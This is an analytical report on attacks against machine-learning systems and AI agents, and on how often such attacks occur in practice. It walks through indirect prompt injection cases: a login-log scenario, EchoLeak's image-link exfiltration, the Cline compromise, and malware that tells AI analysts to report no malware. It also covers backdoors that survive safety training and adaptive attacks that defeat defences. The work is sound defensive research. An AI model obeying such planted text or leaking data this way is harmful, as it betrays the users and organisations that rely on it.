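| Backdoored weights | The model's numbers | Backdoor scanners, searches for triggers | Malware scanning, safe file formats |
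| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Training examples | Provenance records, data screening | Malware scanning, safe file formats |

A security team that only scans for malicious code would approve a backdoored model in safetensors format, while a machine-learning team that only tests behaviour would miss a pickle file that opens a connection to an attacker but still answers every question correctly. One kind of attack can also lead to the other. Hawkins's team reached model registries using the sort of access that stolen cloud credentials provide, and an intruder could plant a backdoor there. A backdoored coding agent can then steal more credentials.

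### Signatures and inventories

Signing a model or package protects users from someone who replaces the file on a download server, but fails if the attacker controls the publisher's account. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes such an attack from June 2026, which involved a self-spreading program called the Miasma worm. The attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to release malicious versions of 32 packages under Red Hat's name. The packages carried signatures meant to certify their integrity, so users who checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

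A model inventory records each model's source, version, file format and fine-tuning data, and the software it runs with. A company can use it to respond to a warning, but not to detect an unknown attack, and there is little published evidence of how much inventories reduce harm. When Kovacs reported the tampered Microsoft releases, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, a company with a good inventory could have looked up which machines had installed them. If a base model had a backdoor, the company would also need to find every model it had fine-tuned from that one, because further training may not remove the backdoor. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one.

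## Language models and agents as an entry point

An attacker can also steer a language model by writing text that the model will read, without changing its weights or training data. Security teams give these models a lot of text when they use them to sort alerts, summarise suspicious mail and explain code. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reports a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Google in which over 90% of security professionals were testing AI against cyber threats or planning to use it. That figure combines tests with plans, so actual use may have been much lower.

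Within a few years, the models used in malware analysis went from reading programs to operating analysis tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how analysts began with small, specialised models, then built tools that could explain a whole program in seconds. Later they connected general-purpose models to their analysis software and let the models work through a sample step by step, sometimes with permission to run commands. A model that can use tools in this way is called an agent.

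### From a log entry to an action

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it, so that the model takes it as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the model and leaves the text in something it will process later, such as an email, a file or even a road sign. (In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model out of its own rules.)

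Suppose a company's agent investigates login alerts and can close those it judges harmless. An attack on it might go like this:

1. The attacker types a sentence into the username box of the company's login page. The login fails, and the server records the sentence in its log.
2. The failed login raises an alert. The agent's software puts the developer's instructions, the details of the alert and the relevant log lines into a single text, the prompt.
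3. The model works out its next step from the whole prompt. If it takes the attacker's sentence for an instruction, it may ask to close the alert.
4. The software closes the alert, because the agent has permission to do so.

The attacker never got past the login page and never had permission to close anything.

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Databases have a similar problem. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can include code that changes what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs that text as code.

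Language models have no equivalent, as David C explained for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the untrusted part or train the model to prioritize their instructions, but this only makes the model less likely to obey untrusted text. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

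He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. On this view, developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work, and should limit the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

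In June 2025 someone anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a malware sample that its author had named Skynet. In it, the author had included a sentence to make any AI model that read the code forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The program looked half-finished, and the researchers could only guess why the author had included the sentence.

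A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more careful attempt in working spyware for Apple computers. The company links the spyware to North Korea with high confidence. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures, formatted to look as if they came from the analyst's own software. SentinelLABS believes the aim was to make an AI agent give up or refuse to continue, which would be an attack on availability. SentinelLABS did not report testing whether the messages worked.

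An automated system that records unfinished analyses as "nothing found" would be especially vulnerable to this trick. Sending them to a person instead would take some time, but the trick would then do little to help the spyware.

### EchoLeak and later leaks

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, phrased as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and wrote an answer containing an image link with confidential data in its address. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

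Graham-Cumming's test spams relied on the same automatic loading of images. Microsoft's defences included a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links and a list of approved web domains. The researchers got past each one.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim published it, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration on a live product and strong evidence that several partial filters can fail together.

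Similar leaks have kept appearing. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a hidden input had made Copilot reveal a password. In the same week, a researcher at the security company Adversa showed that a web page could make the chatbot Grok send out a user's chats and personal information. The page's instructions were encrypted, so text filters apparently did not flag them, and Grok decrypted them itself. Adversa had reported the problem in June, and Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared. A month before that story, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days.

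### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 an attacker caused real damage through an agent that the developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used to sort bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent was based on Anthropic's Claude and started whenever anyone opened a report (Willison, 2026). Its prompt included the report's title, and the agent had permission to run commands and write files.

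Security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed the weakness on February 9. He had tested it on a copy of Cline's project, according to his account in the AI Incident Database. On February 17, someone else used a stolen publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version stayed up for about eight hours and silently installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated.

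Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the compromise to a combination of known weaknesses, namely the injection, poor handling of credentials, and a shared store of build files that the attacker could tamper with. Snyk dates the attack to eight days after Khan's disclosure. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attacker had discovered Khan's test code and used it before he published. Both accounts could be right if the attacker stole the credential before the disclosure and used it afterward.

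LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected developers may be lower, because automated systems also download packages and some people download them twice.

Injected text also appears on ordinary web pages. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched stored copies of public pages for known injection patterns and used its Gemini model and human reviewers to discard false positives. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A search for known patterns will miss new ones, and finding a planted instruction does not show that any agent followed it.

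### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test could adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually in tests that used a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers used programs that repeatedly propose an attack, check the result and revise the text. The table shows their results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

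| Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (Prompt Sandwiching) | above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 96% |
| Separate detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | above 90% |
| Separate detector (PIGuard) | 71% |
| Running the agent twice and comparing its actions (MELON) | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

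Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against the first two defences as little as 1%. MELON's second run replaces the user's request with a harmless summarising task. If the agent tries the same action in both runs, the untrusted text must have prompted it. An attacker who knew this wrote instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and used the detectors' confidence scores to guide their search. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure how much a break would cost a criminal. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

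Human attackers also do well. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while contest participants collectively succeeded at every task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another contest, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

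Low rates per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 8 attempts, compared with about 138 at a rate of 0.5%. These numbers are only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some tasks are much harder than others.

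Newer models resist known attacks far better than older ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks collected in that series of contests worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker. It uses sixteen AI agents that work in pairs, share notes and copy one another's best attempts, and together they get up to 320 tries per task.

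In each of the test's 100 tasks, the attacker tried to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to its task. In one, the attacker had to trick an agent booking a tutoring session into recording someone's blood pressure. The table shows the number of tasks in which each model resisted the attack when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested, ran the search.

| Model under attack | Tasks resisted, 150 tries | Tasks resisted, 320 tries |
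|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The conditions favoured the attacker. Google had switched off the defences it normally runs around its models, and the attacking agents received a score after every try, which an outsider seldom would. A model might have refused an action because it was harmful, without recognising the injection. In a smaller test with these defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash on 6 of 80 tasks within 25 tries. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell how much of the difference in results is due to the defences.

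The attacker's ability made a large difference. When older Gemini models ran the search, none of their attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 tries. A model that looks secure today could therefore become easier to fool when better attacking models appear, even if nobody changes it.

Developers can use automated attackers too. OpenAI trained one to harden GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the hardened model as highly robust to prompt injection, but notes that the attacker had been trained less on images and on attacks spread over several messages.

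### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system within its developer's policy. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

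The proof uses a hypothetical checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The statement here is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of some blocked prompts.

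Suppose the checker could confirm, for one blocked prompt, that only a program of more than *n* bits can produce it. Someone could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a pair, and outputs that prompt. If *n* is a million, writing *n* down takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits has produced a prompt that was supposed to need more than a million. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can never confirm the statement, even where it is true.

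Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof as written supports a narrower claim. The facts that the checker can't confirm concern the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing them. For example, the theorem applies to a filter that rejects every prompt, yet nothing harmful gets past that filter. Such a filter would be useless, but the theorem doesn't show whether a useful one could be robust.

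A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. But there are too many possible prompts for any organisation to test them all, as Vassilev himself notes. His informal argument that language offers endless ways to disguise a request and the experiments on adaptive attacks are better evidence against fixed guardrails than the theorems are.

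The proof does not provide a method for finding a prompt that works, and it does not show how rare such prompts are or how hard they are to find. Whatever one makes of the proof, NIST's practical advice is sound. It recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have.

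### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C relays a simple version for agents, which is that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Anyone on GitHub can report a bug in Cline, but strangers can't run commands on its developers' systems. Under this rule, an agent reading bug reports couldn't either, so a malicious title could at worst get a report filed in the wrong place.

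Under the rule, the agent that investigates login alerts could flag alerts for attention but not close them, because it reads text from anyone on the internet. A company that bought the agent to reduce its backlog of alerts would lose much of the benefit.

Separating untrusted text works better when software enforces it than when the text is only labeled for the model, because adaptive attacks easily overcame the labels. One approach uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and decides what to do. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can return only answers of a fixed kind, such as a number or a date, so an injected command cannot reach the model that acts. An attacker can still make the second model return a false number, so the separation protects the choice of action better than the facts the action relies on.

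Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email away from internal documents in Copilot's prompt. They report that Microsoft has added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, though Copilot then sometimes ignores a relevant one. SentinelLABS advises builders of malware-analysis tools to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. That is hard when the model is supposed to analyse that content, so such a tool should at least run on an isolated machine without valuable credentials.

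Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as publishing software or deleting files. The approver needs to see the exact action, because injected text can also shape the agent's explanation of it. If an agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day, people are likely to start approving requests without reading them.

Requiring human approval would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when the employee's program displayed Copilot's answer, and no one would have thought to require approval for that. Developers therefore have to restrict both which tools an agent can use and what its output can trigger, for instance by blocking automatic loading of outside images.

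David C also recommends logging what the model reads and does, since attackers usually need several tries and failed tool calls may reveal them. Logging works less well if attackers can practise on their own copy of the same product. Limits on permissions contain the damage even when nobody notices the attack, including damage from a coding agent that someone has backdoored through its training data.

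## What attackers want, and what they have done

The protection a learned component needs, including how strictly a company should limit an agent's permissions, depends partly on who is likely to attack it. Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually to find out whether they were possible. A criminal also has to consider whether an attack pays better than an older method.

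### Motives and their cheaper alternatives

| Motive | Likely actors | What they gain | Cheaper conventional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a detector | Spammers, phishers, malware authors | Their mail or program reaches the victim | Logging in with a stolen password |
| Biasing a decision | Spammer groups, fraudsters, insiders | Favourable verdicts again and again | Bribing or deceiving an employee who can overrule the model |
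| Extorting money | Ransomware groups | A ransom | Encrypting ordinary files |
| Stealing a model or data | Competitors, states, customers of a paid service | A product without the cost of developing it | Copying the file with stolen credentials |
| Disrupting a service | Rivals, hostile states, vandals | The victim stops using or trusting the service | Flooding a server with traffic |
| Protest | Artists, website owners, workers | Harm to a company they object to, and publicity | Defacing or flooding the company's website |

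For extortion, theft and disruption, a conventional attack is usually a better choice than an attack on the model. It requires no knowledge of the model, and the attacker can see immediately whether it worked.

Spammers have less choice, because every message they send has to pass the filter. The record of real attacks is therefore clearest for mail filters, from doctored messages in the early 2000s to the mass "not spam" reports that Google described in 2018.

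### Poisoning as protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make future AI models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The Poison Fountain campaign has a similar aim. These protesters don't need a model to produce a particular output, so they don't need a trigger or a target. They can also advertise what they are doing, which would ruin the attack for a spammer.

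Publishing bad text costs very little, but making a chatbot generally unreliable is probably much harder than planting a backdoor in it. Protesters want to spoil ordinary answers, so their text has to compete with everything else in the training data on each subject. There seems to be no public measurement showing that such a campaign has made a commercial model worse.

Workers who prepare the data are better placed to harm a model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. One reported that a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the labelling of training data. This harmed the models and required no technical skill.

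### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were in cybersecurity. The researchers spoke to the person in charge of building models and the person in charge of security at each one.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, which others have repeated.) When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples. One financial company was thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist remarks in 2016. A security analyst said the whole subject "looks futuristic"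 compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

The published results cover fears and preparations but do not include a count of attacks. The sample also excluded startups and was heavily skewed towards security-conscious organisations in the United States and Europe.

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 respondents in an anonymous questionnaire whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked those 24 to describe what had happened.

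| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |

Two of the five cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other three were the sabotaged labels, job seekers who gamed a recruitment system, and a vague report of models "being retrained to provide false outputs". On this reading, about 2% of respondents had experienced a deliberate attack on a model, compared with the 17% who said yes.

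The survey also missed some cases. In answer to a different question, one respondent described users who tried out comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared the results with others. This is a black-box attack, but the respondent had not listed it as one. Another respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. A badly configured filter caused one malware family to dominate the training data, which made the new model worse than the old one.

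Grosse and colleagues included one invented attack to check the answers. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real ones, but some still reported high concern about it, so stated concern is a weak guide to actual danger. Recruitment may also have skewed the results, because the researchers found respondents through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a tool that tests models against attacks.

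Newer surveys report higher numbers but define the attacks more loosely. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* cites the research firm Gartner's finding that 41% of organisations had experienced some kind of AI security incident. Insiders compromising data accounted for 60% of the incidents, and malicious attacks on AI infrastructure for 27%. The second group could include an ordinary break-in at a server that hosts a model. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 security leaders, covered in ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*, 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt. This category is more specific, and the result fits the spread of language models since 2022, but the figure may include failed attempts.

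*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) returned to interviews with industry professionals, mainly to examine how their concerns related to their backgrounds. Such self-reports help show what practitioners recognise and worry about. A detailed reply, such as the one about the labellers, can establish that a type of attack happens. None of these surveys can give a reliable rate of attacks, because respondents can report only those they noticed and understood.

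### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that research had drifted away from what attackers do. The group included academics and people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. They read all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found that 63% of the papers ran tests on images, while only 5% ran them on malware, phishing or network intrusion, and that only 20% experimented on a real system.

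They first argue that an attacker faces a whole system, of which the model is one part. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judges the content of a post. The first check tends to block the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

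Their second argument is about cost. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not calculating an adversarial example. Since plenty of simpler attacks already got past detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?"

An evasion contest in 2021 showed how badly researchers can misjudge cost. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors missed them all. Four teams succeeded. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. By the usual measure, the number of queries, the winners had the cheapest attack, though it relied on deep knowledge of web pages and probably took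 more work. (The winners had also waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their effort.)

The main evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine logos, page layouts and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites and found 9,174 that the detector had passed to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these pages before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others were merely unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a new logo.

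The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, often more than one per page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and disguised the words "Log in" on 6, for example by misspelling related words. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades. None of the pages seemed to have required gradient calculations, though Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attackers could confirm this.

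A more serious limitation is that the sample consists of pages the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have misclassified a really successful adversarial example with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks against learned detectors, but it could easily have missed a few who compute adversarial examples.

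Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their paper for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network detector. This shows that researchers still make the claim, but the 2026 paper adds no new search for cases.

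A later survey reached a similar conclusion about attackers' access. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions of published attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. Every type of attack applied to at least some practitioners, but research often assumed that attackers had information that outsiders seldom have.

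### Cheap tricks still exploit what a model has learned

An image classifier that learned to recognise sharp logos fails on a blurred one. A customer still recognises the bank, so the phisher has exploited a difference between how the model and a person classify the same image, as an adversarial example does. The strings that got malware past Cylance worked similarly. If adversarial machine learning includes every attack on what a model has learned, real attackers have practised it since they first doctored spam to get past learned filters.

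An attacker can also search without gradients. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Google's file-type model, they suggested that a real attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This works like a gradient-based search but chooses each step less efficiently.

Apruzzese and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they write that phishers evade learned detectors "with some degree of success". Their argument is strongest as advice on priorities. A company should test simple tricks first, because a detector trained to resist tiny calculated changes to pixels may still miss a cropped logo. The argument is a weaker reason to ignore calculated attacks, because it depends on how much effort those attacks took in 2022.

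### Whether AI coding agents change the costs

Berlin attributed most of the effort to engineering, and coding agents can write software. An agent can adapt published attack code to a new target, run it and fix what breaks, with much less expert help than before. But the same agent also makes phishing and password theft easier, so the attacker's choice of method might not change.

Attackers might change methods even if AI agents cut the cost of each method by the same proportion. Suppose, using invented figures, that a simple trick costs a phisher $500 and brings in $20,000, while a calculated attack costs $15,000 and brings in $30,000 because more messages get through. The phisher chooses the trick because it earns $19,500 after costs and the calculated attack earns $15,000. If agents cut both costs by 90%, the trick earns $19,950 and the calculated attack $28,500, so the phisher switches.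 The extra cost of the calculated attack has fallen from $14,500 to $1,450, which is less than the extra $10,000 it brings in.

A calculated attack is worthwhile only if it brings in more than a simpler one. Where a blurred logo already gets through often enough, attackers have no reason to do anything harder. Agents can write a search program in minutes, but they also can't remove the obstacles that Facebook's layers create. The search still needs feedback from a system that blocks automated queries and gives no reasons for its decisions.

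As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of a criminal using a coding agent to calculate adversarial examples against a working detector. JadePuffer, the attacker that used a language model to carry out break-ins, chose encryption over anything that required understanding a model. Google DeepMind's attacking agents did well against language models, but they could use a score from each attempt to guide the next. Still, it is reasonable to expect such a case, particularly against products that an attacker can buy and test in private.

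### Gartner's forecast for 2022

Articles on this subject often cite a Gartner forecast that 30% of cyberattacks would soon target machine learning. The *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, an early attack catalogue from Microsoft, MITRE and others, gives the forecast as "30% of cyberattacks by 2022". Apruzzese and colleagues repeat that version, and VentureBeat leaves out the deadline.

The original forecast is narrower. According to Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), "30% of all AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples against AI-powered systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the post that announced the matrix, quotes this wording correctly and dates the forecast to October 2019.

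Gartner did not define "AI cyberattack", and its press release on the same trends put both the protection of AI systems and attackers' own use of AI under AI security (Gartner, 2019). If the term means attacks on AI systems, 30% is unremarkable, since the forecast lists some of the main ways to attack them. The figure would be a bold claim if the term also covers criminals who use AI to write phishing mail, because the total number of AI cyberattacks is then far larger.

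Nobody counted AI cyberattacks in either sense through 2022, so the original forecast cannot be tested. The wider version, however, was almost certainly wrong. If nearly a third of all cyberattacks had involved poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples, the searches and surveys of 2022 would have found far more than a handful of cases.

### Why cases go uncounted

Attacks on machine learning models can be harder to notice than ransomware, which a victim can hardly miss. Successful evasion raises no alarm because the detector records the file as harmless, and poisoning can look like a model getting worse with age. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, reported on a meeting about serious AI incidents and listed late detection among the main problems, along with unclear definitions and weak incentives to disclose.

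Victims who do notice often have no duty to tell anyone. In the United States, CIRCIA, a 2022 law, is meant to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review. CISA had expanded its reporting form to include techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. A company whose agent acted on a planted instruction might record only the resulting credential theft.

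The name given to an event can also make it harder to find. The Cline compromise counts equally well as prompt injection, credential theft or a supply-chain attack, so a search for only one of these may miss it. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk about the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2026) asked whether to class events as accidents, security failures or misuse, and called for common data fields.

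These losses multiply, so if victims noticed 30% of attacks, reported 20% of those and described the attack correctly in half of their reports, a database would contain 3 of every 100 attacks. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Conventional attacks also go unreported, but victims fail to notice far fewer ransomware attacks, so comparing the number of recorded attacks of each kind exaggerates the difference between them.

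Catalogues can also make attacks look more common than they are. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning: 55 from research papers, 26 from MITRE ATLAS (which includes researchers' demonstrations), and only 12 from the AI Incident Database.

NIST held a workshop on these problems in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. According to the agency's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work should cover monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and how to divide responsibility among a model's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users. ("SI" stands for super intelligence. The workshop's slides used "AI" for the same systems.) NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents.

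In the workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management* separates guidance for attacks on AI from guidance for misuse and malfunction. This division makes sense for planning, but a victim may not know at first which kind of event has occurred. The respondents who reported errors in autonomous vehicles could not tell whether anyone had caused them.

Investigators need the exact input, the model's answer and the model's version to settle such a question, so someone must already have been saving all three when the incident happened. Apruzzese and colleagues could study phishing pages only because the detector's owner had kept a record of the pages the detector analysed, including those it was unsure about.

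## How the threat is classified

An investigator who has saved the input, the model's answer and the model's version still has to decide what to call the event. Several published schemes name such events, but their names often differ because the schemes are meant for different readers. A researcher comparing defences needs to know whether the attacker tampered with training, while a company with a flawed product needs to know which version to replace.

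### Barreno's three axes

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed classifying attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which change what a model learns, from exploratory attacks, which probe or deceive the model without changing it. The second, security violation, separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. The third, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks to indiscriminate ones, in which the attacker will accept any success.

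| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Feeding a water plant's detector shifting tank levels until it accepts one planned attack (targeted) | Filling spam with ordinary words so that a filter blocks legitimate mail (indiscriminate) |
| Exploratory | Adding strings from a game to any malware so that Cylance's product passes it (indiscriminate) | Forging lidar echoes to hold one car at a traffic light (targeted) |

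Influence is the most useful axis for choosing a defence, because screening the training data does nothing against an exploratory attack and query limits do little to stop data poisoning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues kept the axes in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010) and used them to organise defences as well as attacks.

Some attacks don't fit these categories well. A backdoor is causative when the attacker plants it but resembles an exploratory attack when the attacker later uses the trigger. Copying a model violates neither integrity nor availability. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, a group that overlapped with Barreno's, addressed this gap in 2011 by adding privacy as another kind of violation.

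### NIST's taxonomy

NIST wanted a common vocabulary that later standards could use. Its first attempt was a draft titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). In 2023, NIST replaced that draft with the first version of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is now in its 2025 edition.

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Severi and colleagues, for example, used correctly labelled files to plant a backdoor in a malware detector. The target is predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, rather than generative AI, which produces text or images. The attack begins in training, and the attacker's goal is to violate integrity. The attacker can add files to the training data but can't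 choose their labels. The taxonomy's index lists this attack as a "clean-label backdoor", number NISTAML.021.

The index in Vassilev and colleagues' report has 23 numbered attacks under five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. Misuse, which means getting a model to do something its developer forbids, applies only to generative AI. Prompt injection has one number although it appears under four headings, while model poisoning has a separate number under each of its three headings. If a company records only the number, its records will therefore show the attacker's goal for model poisoning but not for prompt injection. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index.

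The taxonomy does not rank the attacks or recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on what the system is for. Using it is voluntary, as with most of NIST's guidance.

### The 2026 draft and attacks on agents

The 2025 edition covers the security of agents in less than a page. Its index includes indirect prompt injection, which is how the attacker got into Cline's bug-sorting agent. The index has no good term for the result, an unauthorised release of Cline's software. The nearest entry, "compromising connected resources", appears only under privacy.

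On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, NIST Special Publication 2400-102, and invited comments until December 18. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them alongside the general one. The draft sorts attacks the same way as the 2025 edition, but its contents may still change, so the 2025 numbers are safer to cite for now.

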